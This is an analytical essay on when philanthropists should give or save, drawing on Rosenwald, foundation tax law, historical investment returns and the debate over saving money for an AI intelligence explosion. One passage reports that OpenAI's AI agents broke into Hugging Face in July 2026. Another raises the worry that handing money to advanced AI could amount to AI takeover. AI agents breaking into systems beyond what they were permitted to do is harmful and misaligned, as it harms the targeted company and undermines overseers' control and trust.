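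Over a century, though, even a little spending greatly reduces the final sum. If the families sold 3% of their shares each year, they would hold about $413 billion in 2126, less than a twentieth of what the fund would have. A commenter on Bouchard's post, groundsloth, argues that this matters because a patient fund aims to help the poorest people of 2126, most of whom don't exist yet. Money given to their ancestors reaches them only after each generation has spent some of it, and nobody knows today whose descendants will be poor. Bouchard's argument is therefore more convincing when the fund would make living people wait.

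Trammell replied in the same discussion that donors should do what is best for people and their descendants, and so should be more patient than recipients who discount their own future or care less about their descendants than about themselves. He thereby accepts part of the charge of paternalism, which is strongest when the person who wants the money now would also be the one to get it later. When someone else would get it later, the donor is choosing between two people, as donors always do. A funder with zero time preference can therefore reject Bouchard's argument, but only if she cares much more about wellbeing than about letting people control their own lives.

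Recipients may also have better investments available to them than shares. Another commenter, David T, cites trials of cash transfers in which a durable tin roof returned at least 19% a year, because the family no longer had to replace a cheaper roof every two years. Groundsloth replies that such gains fade over generations. If a gift raises a parent's income by 10% and each generation passes on half of its advantage, the children earn 5% more, the grandchildren 2.5% more and the great-grandchildren 1.25% more. Over those three generations, or about 75 years, a fund that earns 5% a year grows about 39-fold.

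David T points out that a family's gains spread to more people as it grows. With three children in each generation, the total gain in this example grows by half every 25 years, or about 1.6% a year, which is still well below the market return. So a high return on a roof makes giving now more valuable, but it doesn't show that the benefits will grow as fast as a fund for a century.

### Problems that become more expensive

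Bouchard's second argument is about the rising cost of saving lives, and it applies fully to a funder with zero time preference. At $5,500 a life, $10 billion saves about 1,818,000 people today. Bouchard supposes that in a century the poorest countries will be as rich as the United States is now, and that saving a life there will cost $7.5 million. The fund's $8.68 trillion would then save 1,157,000 people, 36% fewer.

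In this example, costs rise about 7.5% a year, half a percentage point faster than the fund grows. This result depends on a century of rapid growth in the poorest countries, which Bouchard says is highly uncertain. It also depends on the date, because costs should rise more slowly once those countries have caught up. If costs then rose 2% a year while the fund still earned 7%, the fund would do more good than the immediate gift after about ten more years. Trammell makes a similar point in the comments. He claims only that there is probably some later date when giving does more good, not that waiting exactly 100 years is best.

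The rate of return matters at least as much as the spending date. If the fund earned 5% instead of 7%, it would hold about $1.3 trillion after a century and save about 175,000 people, less than a tenth as many as the gift today. It would need about 80 more years to match the gift, and it would have to last all 180 years.

Early action is not always cheaper. Jason, another commenter, imagines a donor in 1900 who wants to promote gay rights. He thinks she would achieve little then and would do better to save her money until attitudes began to change. Bouchard replies that attitudes changed because people campaigned, so counting only a late donor's gift leaves out the cost of the campaigning that made it effective. Jason answers that money could not have sped up some of the changes that mattered, such as the decline of religious influence.

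A patient funder can leave a campaign's early work to less patient donors if they will pay for it anyway. If nobody else will, waiting may only delay the campaign. She has another reason to spend now if she believes she is living in a decisive period, but that reason depends on whether anyone can recognise such a period in time to act.

### Rosenwald and the foundations that close

Julius Rosenwald, who made his fortune at the retailer Sears, Roebuck, opposed permanent endowments. In 1928 he gave his foundation, the Julius Rosenwald Fund, another $2 million, bringing it to about $20 million. He told the trustees to spend all of it, capital as well as income, within 25 years of his death. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Julius Rosenwald's Crusade*, an extract from a biography by his grandson Peter Ascoli, reports that he also wanted to prevent bureaucracy. He allowed no trustee except himself and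 the Fund's president to serve more than six years in a row.

Rosenwald gave two main reasons in a magazine article, which JTA's *J. D. B. News Letter* (1929) quotes at length. He thought saving money for the distant future implied a lack of confidence in later generations, whom he expected to be just as humane and capable. It would also let the fortunes of his own day influence the nation's affairs 500 or 1,000 years later. When he announced his gift to the Fund, he told JTA that forecasting society's needs a century ahead was "foolhardy".

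Rosenwald's examples were charities that had outlived their purpose. Bryan Mullanphy left money to help travellers stranded in St Louis on their way west by covered wagon. The railway then made such journeys obsolete, and the money sat unused because the terms of the gift allowed no other purpose. Franklin's gifts to Boston and Philadelphia were meant to help young craftsmen who had finished apprenticeships, a class that Rosenwald thought had disappeared.

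Other writers object to letting the dead direct money at all. In 1833 the philosopher John Stuart Mill called it folly to let a dead man's intentions on a single day bind later centuries (*Now or Forever*, The Chronicle of Philanthropy). Lam (2019), in *The Invisible Hand from the Grave*, imagines people leaving a vote in their wills for use in every future election. Their views would be permanently out of date, and the results could neither help nor harm them.

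These objections apply most strongly to donors who fix a purpose forever. The managers of the Patient Philanthropy Fund, by contrast, can choose causes that suit the time. But the objections still partly apply to a fund with an open purpose, because it keeps its influence and someone has to choose who controls it.

Rosenwald's claim that later generations can look after themselves combines two ideas. The first is that they will have enough money and goodwill to meet their own needs, so a gift to them does less good. This matters to a patient funder, but it could be false. Harvard's president, A. Lawrence Lowell, wrote to Rosenwald that he was less sure that future generations would be as generous. The second is that rich people should use their fortunes to help their contemporaries and their children, and no one later. A funder with zero time preference has no reason to accept this, because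 it gives people less weight for being born later.

In 1929 Rosenwald suggested letting trustees spend up to 5% or 10% of the capital each year in addition to the income, rather than everything at once. If they spent 10% a year, about 7% of the capital would remain after 25 years, and at 5% a year about 28% would remain. Because neither rate would use up the capital, his Fund also needed a closing date.

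The Rosenwald Fund helped build 5,300 schools for Black children in the segregated South. Inside Philanthropy's *The Godfather of Spend-down* argues that a permanent foundation spending 5% a year would have built only a small fraction of them, leaving many children with much worse schooling or none. A larger fund could have built schools later, but those children would have been too old to attend them. This alone doesn't settle the question for a funder who values people equally at all times, because later children count too. But the schools filled a gap that segregation had created, and a funder who waited might not have found an equally good opportunity.

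The Fund's investments also show the risk of waiting. It held only Sears shares, whose price fell from $190 in October 1929 to $10 in June 1932, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Rosenwald Fund a Precursor of the Gates Foundation*. Selling one share before the crash would have funded as large a grant as selling 19 at the bottom. The Fund survived and became the first foundation to deliberately spend its whole endowment, according to My Jewish Learning's *Julius Rosenwald*.

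A few other donors followed him. Chuck Feeney, who founded The Atlantic Philanthropies, gave away $8 billion, and *In Defense of the Forever Foundation* suggests that he inspired Bill Gates and MacKenzie Scott. The Gates Foundation was originally meant to be perpetual. Boston Review's *Perpetual Giving Machines* describes a later plan to close it within 20 years of its trustees' deaths, and Gates has since decided to close it in 2045.

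A Boston Review article discusses whether closing the foundation conflicts with its principle that every life has equal value. Closing need not conflict with that principle if the money can do more good in the next few decades than later, but it would if the closing date were chosen only on the grounds that people alive today matter more.

### The public cost of unspent money

Most large donors still choose permanence. *“Deliberate Deployment” or Perpetuity?* (Schmidt, 2013) says advisers usually tell newly rich donors to set up a foundation that lasts forever and pays out the legal minimum each year. In the United States, taxpayers help fund these foundations. A donor deducts her gift from her taxable income when she makes it, even if the foundation doesn't spend the money for decades, and the foundation pays little or no tax on its investment earnings. *Pay It Forward?* (Galle, 2016) argues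 that this rewards delay. *The Quick (Spending) and the Dead* (Galle, 2021) reports that the combined tax benefits can amount to a government matching grant of 70% or more of the gift.

Suppose a donor who pays 40% tax gives $1 million to a foundation, which invests it at 5% for 30 years. The government gives up $400,000 in tax at the start. After 30 years, the gift has grown to $4.3 million. At the same rate, the government's $400,000 would have grown to $1.7 million, which is still 40% of the total. Michael Klausner, another law professor, similarly argues that the delay does not reduce the present value of the public's contribution if the foundation invests as well as the government would have.

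Galle replies that what matters is how much good the money does. He expects later spending to do less good because future people will probably be richer, and because foundations will have to fund less valuable projects as their total wealth grows. Managers may also drift from what donors wanted. These reasons don't depend on valuing future lives less, so a patient funder has to include them in her estimates of cost growth and the chance of loss. Galle points out that she can still wait without using a foundation, by keeping the money herself and giving it when the time is right. In the comments on Bouchard's post, Jason notes that she would then give up the guarantee that the money will go to charity.

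US law makes private foundations spend 5% of their assets each year, but salaries and other administrative costs count towards that minimum. Donor-advised funds have no minimum, and a foundation can potentially meet its own by moving money into one. More than a dozen states also discourage fast spending by presuming that managers who spend more than about 7% in a year have failed in their duty.

Galle found in tax returns from 1985 to 2011 that foundations with no recent gifts spend close to the 5% minimum. In a 2021 essay, he tries to explain why by examining what happens when a foundation's last living donor dies. The spending rate falls by about 7%, and administrative costs relative to grants rise by about 12%. Because the timing of a death is largely random, Galle concludes that the loss of the donor's oversight causes the change. He thinks managers who no longer answer to a donor run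 the foundation partly for their own comfort and security.

The rise in overhead supports that reading. The fall in spending is harder to interpret, because a very patient donor might have wanted it. Still, the evidence suggests that a foundation's spending rate can depend on who oversees its managers, as well as on when its founder thinks money does the most good.

Galle also argues that foundations can afford to spend more. After inflation, the average dollar in his data earned between 9.3% and 10.1% a year, about twice the legal minimum payout. But the median foundation earned only about 5% or 6%, and the period included long rises in share prices. Even if a 9% return lasted, it wouldn't follow that a patient funder should spend 9%, because at η = 1 her best spending rate doesn't depend on the return.

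Galle also argues for faster spending because new gifts keep arriving. With these gifts and investment returns, foundations could have grown by an average of about 18% a year if they had spent nothing. If new donors will replace what foundations spend, today's foundations have less reason to save for later years.

He accepts one reason to save, to have money for recessions and disasters, when donations fall and needs rise. But he finds that foundations spend no more in recessions, and perhaps slightly less. One cause may be that the legal minimum for spending depends on the previous year's assets, which tend to lose value when the economy slows. In his simulation, raising the minimum to 7% during recessions increased spending in those years by 26%. Managers of a patient fund who say they are waiting for a crisis would have to act quite differently from the foundations he studied.

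The arguments for spending now don't settle how much spending the law should require. On a conference panel, Galle, Klausner and a third speaker, who wrote *When Does Charity Do the Most Good?*, agreed that economics could not determine whether the law or foundation managers should speed up spending.

### Gifts that work as investments

Spending on research, training and recruiting donors can increase what a cause is able to do later. Galle compares this spending with saving by treating both as investments. A dollar in a fund that earns r_i a year for n years grows to (1 + r_i)^n, and a dollar spent on a project whose benefits grow at r_s for m years is worth (1 + r_s)^m. If n and m are equal, the dollar with the higher rate is worth more.

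Klausner thinks a project beats saving only if its benefits continue forever and grow faster than the foundation's investments. Galle replies that foundations don't last forever either, and few are more than a century old. Suppose a project's benefits grow 20% a year for ten years and then stop growing. Each dollar spent is worth about $6.20 by then, and a fund earning 5% needs about 37 years to match it. If the benefits come back to the cause as money, the funder can reinvest the $6.20 and stay ahead permanently, but she usually can't reinvest better health or higher incomes for the recipients.

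Recruiting donors is the clearest case of spending that brings money back. Giving What We Can estimated that each dollar it received brought in $6. If that money arrives after five years, the return is about 43% a year, but if it takes 20 years, the return is about 9%. If the new donors would have given half of it anyway, the return over 20 years falls to about 5.6% a year, barely above the 5% that shares might earn. Whether recruiting now beats saving therefore depends on when the money arrives and how much of it is new.

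Research can have a similar effect, because a grant that tests a new method also helps other funders choose later grants. Rosenwald wrote that "real endowments are not money, but ideas", and the Alicia Patterson Foundation credits foundation money with helping to create hospices and the 911 emergency line. Trammell expects later donors to know more, but that will happen only if someone pays for the research, and a patient funder in a neglected field can't rely on others to pay for it.

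The benefits of early grants can also fade. In the comments on Bouchard's post, Jason imagines a donor with $1 million for a cause that almost nobody else supports. If he spends it now, the organisations he funds may close when the money runs out, and their research will go out of date. If he invests it at 7% a year, he will have about $29 million in 50 years, which may be enough to keep the field going until other donors join.

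High returns from recruiting cannot last, because the people who are easiest to persuade tend to join first. A cause that kept growing so fast would also reach the limits of the world economy much sooner than a fund invested in shares would. If donors started with a millionth of the world's wealth, and their wealth grew 20% a year while the world's grew 3%, they would own everything in about 90 years.

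A funder should therefore pay for work such as recruiting donors only until the next dollar spent on it earns no more than the market. If the first million spent on recruiting earns 30% a year, the second 15%, the third 7% and the fourth 4%, and shares earn 5%, a funder with $10 million should spend three million on recruiting and keep the rest for shares or direct help. This reasoning also applies to a funder with zero time preference. But recruiting donors does not yet help the people the cause is meant to help, so the funder still has to decide when to start spending on them directly.

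## The case for saving until AI progress is fastest

The waits described so far last decades or centuries, but a donor who expects AI to transform the economy within a few years can consider a much shorter one. William MacAskill and Tom Davidson discussed this option in Forethought's July 2026 podcast episode *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?* Both are senior research fellows at Forethought, a research organisation, and Davidson has written reports on when advanced AI might arrive and how fast progress could then become.

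They argue that large donors should keep most of their money invested for now and spend it during an intelligence explosion, a period when AI progress becomes much faster because AI systems are improving AI. They were talking informally about early-stage research, so their views are provisional.

### The steps of the argument

MacAskill and Davidson first claim that a donor who takes this prospect seriously should expect her investments to grow enormously, plausibly by 10 to 100 times, because markets don't seem to have priced it in. If that took five years, her investments would grow 58% to 151% a year, compared with the 5% or 7% in the earlier examples.

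The second step concerns hiring. A charity that receives ten times its usual budget can rarely do ten times as much, because it has to find, train and manage the extra staff. MacAskill and Davidson think that AI systems able to replace human workers would remove this limit and let organisations grow about as fast as their budgets.

The two steps reinforce each other. Suppose a year of research work costs $200,000 today and AI can later do the same work for $2,000. A donor with $1 million can buy five years of research now. If she invests the money until it has grown tenfold and then buys at the lower price, she can get 5,000 years. She could have AI researchers work on computer security, defences against engineered diseases, or interpretability, the study of how AI systems arrive at their outputs. MacAskill and Davidson also mention neglected fields that need little equipment, such as population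 ethics.

They also expect bargains. When intellectual work becomes cheap, other prices will change relative to it, and rules designed for slower progress may stop making sense. They give the example of patents, which typically last twenty years, a very long monopoly if AI can do decades of research in months. They think donors who adapt faster than large institutions will find "crazy philanthropic bargains" for a limited time.

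MacAskill and Davidson expect money to buy the most just after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do almost any intellectual work people can do. They therefore disagree with donors who assume they must spend everything before AGI.

### Their own doubts

MacAskill and Davidson raise several objections themselves, including that new donors could crowd out the money that earlier donors saved and that a richer world might offer worse opportunities for giving. But they also warn that spending too much too early could attract grifters or distort a field.

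A donor's values may also drift while she saves. MacAskill and Davidson discuss ways to keep her future self from redirecting the money, such as irrevocably giving it to an independent foundation whose constitution limits what it can do. But she then can't oversee the managers, and Galle found that foundations spent less and had higher overheads after their last living donor died.

MacAskill worries most that people may learn to give well only through real-world trials run one after another. AI could shorten the thinking between trials, but a trial that follows patients for two years would still take two years. If learning to give away very large sums works like this, a donor who starts during the intelligence explosion will have started too late.

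They also think the case for waiting is much weaker for small donors. One likely reason is that a donor with $10,000 can put all of it into the best opportunity available today, while a donor with $10 billion would soon have to fund worse ones. Trammell's reason for a small patient funder to wait is that less patient funders leave too little money for later years, but this no longer applies if AI makes many donors rich.

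### Five per cent or half

Manifund, an organisation that helps donors fund charitable projects, replied in August 2026 with *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*. According to this reply, MacAskill estimated in a draft that a large donor might want to give 5% of her current philanthropic budget before the end of 2029. Manifund puts the figure at 30–50%. A donor with $10 billion would give $500 million by MacAskill's estimate and $3–5 billion by Manifund's.

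The 5% comes only from this account by MacAskill's critics, who saw the draft before publication. The draft doesn't seem to have been published since. At the end of November 2026, Forethought's *William MacAskill* page listed no articles by him on when to give, and the latest article listed was from June.

MacAskill thinks donors should still take the good opportunities they already see, which he puts at perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Manifund quotes him as dividing philanthropy into ordinary giving, investing to give more later, and spending now on whatever will help donors give faster and more effectively at the crucial time. He thinks the third will often look best.

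Manifund partly agrees, but thinks ordinary giving already does much of this preparation. New organisations need time to work out what to do and to earn people's trust. Donors need time too, because they learn by making grants and checking the results. On the 5% plan, the donor with $10 billion would give about $150 million a year until the end of 2029. If the rest then grew tenfold and she spent it over two years, she would give about $47 billion a year, more than 300 times as much. Manifund doubts that donors can increase their giving this sharply and cites MacKenzie Scott as the classic case, but offers no evidence of how well her grants worked.

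A case from July 2026 supports the point about organisations. OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI brought in two outside organisations to investigate. One was Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Redwood runs on a $36 million grant from the grantmaker Coefficient Giving. A donor who had waited for the crisis before giving could not have built an experienced team that month.

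Some work also depends on physical processes. Denkenberger, commenting on the forum version of Manifund's reply (Carol N, 2026), gives the examples of growing plants under simulated nuclear winter conditions and building pilot factories. He thinks the risk of nuclear war and pandemics will rise sharply close to AGI, so people need to build resilience well before then.

Manifund also thinks donors could usefully spend much more than MacAskill suggests. It expects Americans to spend $20 billion on the 2026 election, and considers wise leadership during an intelligence explosion extremely valuable. That spending shows that large sums can be spent on politics, but not how much good another dollar would do. US law also bars charitable foundations from funding candidates' campaigns. Manifund's other suggestions include giving $100 million to its own regranting programme, in which it has an interest.

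### The donor's share of all giving

Manifund mainly argues that other donors' money will grow too. People who expect an intelligence explosion mostly hold AI shares already, and many of the largest future donors work at AI companies. If a donor's impact is proportional to her share of all philanthropic funding, investing in AI may not increase her impact.

In Manifund's example, a donor can give $1 billion this year and provide half of all funding. If she waits until her money has grown tenfold, she has $10 billion. But the $100 billion a year that Manifund expects from new donors will also have grown tenfold, to $1 trillion a year. Her share will then be about 1%, so on this measure her money does about fifty times as much good if she gives it now.

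Let M be the factor by which her fund grows, and m the factor by which other donors' investments grow. Let O₀ be what the others give now and O₁ what they would give later if their investments had not grown at all. Her share rises by waiting only if

M / m > O₁ / O₀.

In Manifund's example, M and m are both 10, so the tenfold return cancels out and the left side is 1. The right side is 100, because the other donors give $1 billion now and would later give $100 billion. She could still gain by waiting if other donors missed most of the rise in AI shares, but her fund would have to grow more than a hundred times as much as theirs.

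Estimates of O₁ vary considerably. Alexander Berger, the chief executive of Coefficient Giving, told Semafor that AI wealth would add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, which he compared to four or five Gates Foundations. Stan notes that this was a modelled projection that depended on both Anthropic and OpenAI listing on the stock market. Anthropic has since listed, according to Chen (2026) in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*. MacAskill told *The Sunday Times* in November that the listing would release a great deal of charitable money "in a staggered way over the next year", according to nescio13 (2026) in *On Existential Risk, and Michael Nielsen’s Future*.

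With Berger's $40 billion in place of Manifund's $100 billion, the donor's later share is 2.4%, still far below half. The more important uncertainty is where the new money will go. Manifund's donor provides half of a $2 billion total, which must cover only a small group of causes, since Berger's comparison implies that the Gates Foundation alone spends $8–10 billion a year. New donors will also give to universities, hospitals and much else. If only 5% of Berger's $40 billion went to her causes, O₁ would be $3 billion, made up of $2 billion in new money and the $1 billion that others already give. Waiting would then cut her share from 50% to 25%, so each dollar held back would lose some of its value but not nearly all of it.

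The share model also assumes that a donor's money becomes less useful in exact proportion as other donors give more. MacAskill and Davidson's point about hiring is a reason to doubt this. If AI workers let a field put a hundred times as much money to good use, a donor who provides 1% of that money may still do a great deal of good.

### Testing the two sides with the spending formula

The share model closely matches the η = 1 case, where the good a small donor does is roughly her share of the total. For a single planner, the return also cancels out at η = 1, which is a problem for MacAskill and Davidson's first step.

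A simple case with two periods, one before the intelligence explosion and one during it, shows how much the best timing of spending depends on η. Suppose that all donors with the same aims pool their money, that a given amount of spending is equally valuable in either period, and that they face no risk of losing the fund. The table gives the share of today's money that they should spend before the explosion.

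| Curvature | Money grows 10 times | Money grows 100 times |
|---|---|---|
| η = 0.5 | 9% | 1% |
| η = 1 | 50% | 50% |
| η = 2 | 76% | 91% |

At η = 1, philanthropists should spend half their resources before the explosion, whatever the return. Half is the top of Manifund's range. At η = 2, higher returns are a reason to spend more now.

MacAskill can reach 5% in two ways. If η is 0.5, 5% is the best share to spend now when money grows 19-fold, which is well within his range of returns. This requires the value of extra spending to fall slowly, and his main reason to expect that is the claim that AI will remove hiring limits. If η is 1, doubling spending during the explosion must do 19 times as much good as doubling it now. The cheap research and the bargains could supply some of that, but the large return cannot. At η = 1, Manifund's 30–50% implies that doubling spending during the explosion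 does 1 to 2.3 times as much good as doubling it now.

Either percentage applies to the combined money of everyone with the same aims, including people who have not started giving. Suppose these donors have $300 billion in total, but only $10 billion of it is available to spend before 2030. If the group should spend 5% by then, that is $15 billion, so the people who hold the $10 billion should spend all of it, even though they accept MacAskill's figure. If the group has only $20 billion in total, 5% is $1 billion, and the people with $10 billion available can save $9 billion. MacAskill's advice to an individual donor therefore holds only if most of the new money goes to aims she doesn't share, or if other donors spend heavily before 2030.

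### Selling AI shares to give now

For employees and early investors in AI companies, saving usually means keeping shares in a single company or industry. Chen asked several people who know about AI safety funding how likely it was that Anthropic, OpenAI and similar companies would lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One of them reported a 10% estimate from Claude, Anthropic's AI model, but said they would have guessed higher.

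A 10% chance of an 80% fall means an average loss of 8%, or about 4% a year. That is several times the risk of loss in the earlier examples, but still small compared with even a modest chance of a tenfold gain. A more serious problem is that many donors would lose money at the same time. Chen suspects that large funders of AI safety such as Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, AI company employees and the OpenAI Foundation are also heavily exposed to AI. Stan adds that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on how highly investors value them.

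Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI shares rise tenfold, a 10% chance that they fall by 80%, and a 70% chance that they stay where they are. Every other donor holds AI shares. A dollar left in those shares always keeps the same share of total funding. A dollar moved into cash has a tenth of its old share after a boom and five times its old share after a crash. On average it is worth

0.2 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 5 + 0.7 × 1 = 1.22

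times as much as the dollar left in shares. So on Manifund's model a donor should sell at least some AI shares, even if she doesn't give the proceeds away immediately. Giving them away now would be better still if total funding is about to grow quickly.

But a crash might also mean that AI progress has stalled, and one of the people Chen asked suggested that money for AI safety would then be worth much less. If that money were worth a fifth as much, the dollar in cash would be worth 0.82 on average and the dollar in shares 0.92, and she should keep the shares. For a donor who cares mainly about AI risk, shares that rise when AI progress is fast are worth more when she most needs the money. A donor who funds bed nets has no such reason to hold them, so for her the risk of a crash counts fully in favour of selling.

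One reader of Manifund's reply doubted that any donor could count on such returns. If they were that easy to earn, he wrote, anyone in a position to follow MacAskill's advice should instead start a competitor to Jane Street, a highly profitable trading firm. The objection matters less to an employee who already owns the shares, though she still has to decide whether they are underpriced.

### Whether the money would still matter

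Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, called MacAskill's position "bonkers", according to a passage Denkenberger quotes in a comment on Carol N's post. Mowshowitz thinks donors who expect an intelligence explosion soon should spend their money as fast as possible to make it go well. He argues that later, either everyone will be dead, humanity will already have lost, or things will be going well and funding will be plentiful. In every case "the points of highest leverage will be gone". He accepts that donors may hedge against different futures. He also objects that investing in AI may speed up the problem. This objection applies most clearly to donors who buy newly issued shares, because their money goes to the company.

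The chance of disaster alone does not defeat the case for saving. Suppose there is a 25% chance that a donor's money will still matter during the explosion, and that each dollar will then do half as much good as it does now. Without growth, a saved dollar is worth 0.125 of a dollar spent now. If her money grows tenfold, it is worth 1.25, so saving is slightly better. But if other donors' money also grows tenfold and η is 1, their growth cancels the benefit of hers, and the saved dollar is again worth 0.125. Mowshowitz's claim that funding will be plentiful therefore matters more to the case for saving than his claim that everyone may be dead.

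The spending formula also shows how pessimistic the critics need to be. Spending 5% of a fund from August 2026 to the end of 2029 works out to about 1.5% a year, not far above the 1% that suits a patient funder with a 1% yearly risk of loss. Spending 30–50% works out to 10–20% a year. At η = 1, a single patient funder would spend that much only if she thought her money had a 10–20% chance of becoming useless each year. A donor who expects AI to kill everyone or take control within a decade might well think so. Manifund doesn't need to be that pessimistic, because it also expects the new donors to make the funder's money less valuable.

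Manifund is also concerned about control. It says MacAskill suggests that a donor could eventually "offload" the running of her foundation to an aligned AI (one that reliably does what people intend), which would act as her proxy. Manifund replies that waiting until AI is much more capable and then giving it hundreds of billions of dollars to solve alignment sounds like letting AI take over. It would rather scale up the use of AI for good while people still have some control.

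This objection is strongest for alignment research. A donor who saves to hire AIs as alignment researchers must be able to trust their work before anyone has solved the problem she is paying them to solve, and the Hugging Face breach is a reason to doubt that she could. The objection is weaker for work that people can check independently, such as testing a new vaccine. The donor could also spend part of her money now on ways to check AI research, which MacAskill would probably count as preparation for the crucial period.

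Carol N thinks the disagreement with Mowshowitz comes partly from different views of what is at stake. As she describes it, MacAskill believes that if humanity survives, the future could be anywhere from mediocre to extraordinarily good, so aiming for the best futures is worth more than preventing extinction. If the chance of extinction is 10% and the average surviving future achieves a tenth of what is possible, removing the risk would add 1% of the value of the best possible future. Raising the average surviving future from a tenth to a fifth would add 9%, with the risk unchanged.

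A donor who accepts this has less reason to hurry, and once the intelligence explosion has started, she may see more clearly how to influence the long run. MacAskill and Mia Taylor, both researchers at Forethought, returned to these aims in October in *How Philanthropy Might Help Us Reach Better Futures* (2026). They discussed spending on AI labour during the explosion, what money might be for after superintelligence, and problems other than an AI takeover. They also suggested that wealthy donors consider delegating much of their giving to others.

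But large stakes don't mean that money will still be able to influence the outcome later. If a few companies or governments settle the most important questions early in the explosion, a donor who waited may find that nobody needs her money. Saving works only if those decisions stay open long enough for her to spend it, and if money can influence the people or AI systems making them.

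## Whether investment returns outrun the rising cost of doing good

A donor gains by waiting only if her fund grows faster than the cost of what she will eventually buy. The worked example at the start assumed a return of 5% a year and cost growth of 3%. Long records of share prices support a return of about 5%, with a wide margin of error. The evidence on cost growth is much thinner, and in global health, cost growth mostly determines whether R is above or below zero.

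### What shares and bonds have returned

The *Global Investment Returns Yearbook 2026* (Dimson, Marsh and Staunton, 2026) puts the return on US shares from 1900 to 2025 at 6.6% a year after inflation. Long-term US government bonds returned 1.6% and Treasury bills (short-term government debt) 0.5%. Over those 126 years, a dollar in shares grew to $3,296 in real terms and a dollar in bonds to $7.50. Shares did best in all 21 countries with unbroken records, but the margin varied widely. According to Ara (2026), they beat bonds by five percentage points a year in the United States and by about two in Spain.

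Past US stock returns are a poor guide for a donor choosing today. US shares did so well that they now make up about 62% of the value of the world's stock markets, which nobody in 1900 could have known. The average for the 21 countries with unbroken records is also too high, because it leaves out places where revolutions wiped out shareholders, as in Russia in 1917 and China in 1949.

A world index reduces this problem because it includes markets that did badly. The world index in London Business School's *Global Investment Returns Yearbook 2026* (2026) covers 90 countries, and the previous edition is the source of the 5.2% long-run global return used in the model of poor people's incomes. From 1900 to 2025, emerging-market shares returned 6.9% a year in dollars before inflation, compared with 8.5% for developed markets. After US inflation, the returns were about 3.9% and 5.4%. Over a century,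 $1 grows to about $46 at 3.9%, $160 at 5.2% and $600 at 6.6%.

More recent returns are lower. Global shares have returned 3.5% a year since 2000, according to Investment News NZ's report on the 2025 yearbook. For today's children, Dimson and colleagues project returns of 4.2% for global shares, 2.0% for bonds and 3.4% for a portfolio with 60% in shares and 40% in bonds, according to the trade publication Investment Officer.

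Any single fund could do much better or worse than these averages. In 20 countries outside the United States, the yearly real return on shares had an average standard deviation of about 23 percentage points. If each year's return were independent, the average return over 50 years would have a standard deviation of about 3.3 points, so a market with a true average of 5% could easily average 2% or 8% a year over that time. Shares and bonds have each lost more than 70% of their real value on several occasions, although a 60:40 mixture never lost more than half.

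A patient fund has no obvious way to beat the market. *Should Patient Philanthropists Invest Differently?*, an essay on a forum for effective altruists, starts from the economist Robert Merton's 1969 result that an investor's discount rate affects how fast she should spend but not what she should hold. The essay then tests two complications using US and UK share returns that Jordà and co-authors compiled back to 1870. Share prices tend slightly to recover after long falls, which makes shares a little safer for someone who can wait. But the true average return is unknown, which makes shares riskier over long periods, and the essay treats it as uncertain by about two percentage points either way. Together, the two effects hardly change what a patient funder should hold.

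The essay also discusses private equity, which patient investors can hold because they don't need the money soon. Private equity funds in the United States have historically beaten public shares by about 3% a year, but investors could have matched those returns by borrowing to buy small, cheap public companies. So a patient funder should probably plan on the market return.

### What it costs to help

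GiveWell's range of $3,500 to $5,500 per life saved is for a single point in time, and there is no simple way to derive a trend from it. A reader of *A simple case for patient philanthropy* suggested comparing GiveWell's top charities over the years. The reader believed that the charities' effectiveness had not changed much, but that GiveWell had changed what it counts as a life saved, with an unclear effect on the comparison.

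The smallpox comparison gives a very different result. The cost of saving a life has risen from $27 then to about $4,500 now, or about 11% a year for nearly half a century. That is faster than shares have grown in any of the long averages above, though smallpox was an exceptional case.

The cost of saving a life can rise even when the price of a treatment does not. A hypothetical charity spends $5 to protect a child for a year and prevents one death for every 1,000 children protected, so it saves a life for $5,000. Over the next 25 years, better food and clinics halve an unprotected child's risk of dying from the disease. The charity must then protect 2,000 children to prevent one death, so saving a life costs $10,000, a rise of 2.8% a year. Rising local wages would increase the cost further.

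Donors also raise the cost of doing good by using up the cheapest opportunities, but only to a limit, because they can always give cash instead. If the best health programmes do ten times as much good per dollar as cash, using them all up would make doing good ten times as expensive, on top of the effect of rising incomes. This would add about 4.7% a year to cost growth if it took 50 years, or about 2.3% if it took a century. After that, the cost of doing good would depend only on the cost of helping people with cash.

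Discovering better ways to give lowers the cost of doing good. Between 2015 and 2018, GiveWell's highest estimate of how much good its best charities do per dollar, relative to cash transfers, rose by 50%. A donor who waited those three years could therefore do up to 50% more good per dollar, before counting investment returns, though changes in GiveWell's methods may explain part of the rise.

Income growth among the poorest, 2.62% a year over 35 years, is the most reliable number available. It tracks the income at the top of the world's poorest tenth, and many of the families in that group 35 years ago have since left it. This is the right measure for a donor who will always look for the poorest people alive. This rate may fall if the people who remain in the group live mainly in slow-growing countries, and then g would fall too.

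### A field where costs fall

Technology has cut the cost of computing for decades. Moore's law usually refers to the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip. In a June 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Trammell offered a "pessimistic framing" of it, that the value of computation halves every 18 months. At that rate, a fixed amount of computing becomes about 37% cheaper each year, and a fund earning 5% a year could buy about 67% more of it each year. Someone who wants to pay for a large calculation, such as a search for new drugs, therefore has a reason to wait.

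In Trammell's framing, computing prices fall so fast because people keep running out of good uses for computing, so a fund that can buy a thousand times as much may not do a thousand times as much good. Prices can also rise. Patel noted that an H100, an AI chip made by Nvidia, cost more to rent than it had three years earlier, although better chips were available. He attributed this to improvements in AI models, which let people do more valuable things with the same chip. For a donor who wants to run AI models, g was therefore positive over those three years.

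### The net return in global health

The table shows four estimates of the return minus three estimates of cost growth. The first two columns cover cash gifts to poor people, with η for the recipient at 1 and at 1.59. The third adds the 2.3% a year by which costs would rise if donors took a century to use up programmes ten times as good as cash.

| Return on shares | Cash, η = 1 (g = 2.6%) | Cash, η = 1.59 (g = 4.2%) | Best programmes run out (g = 6.6%) |
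|---|---|---|---|
| World since 2000: 3.5% | 0.9% | −0.7% | −3.1% |
| Projection: 4.2% | 1.6% | 0.0% | −2.4% |
| World since 1900: 5.2% | 2.6% | 1.0% | −1.4% |
| United States since 1900: 6.6% | 4.0% | 2.4% | 0.0% |

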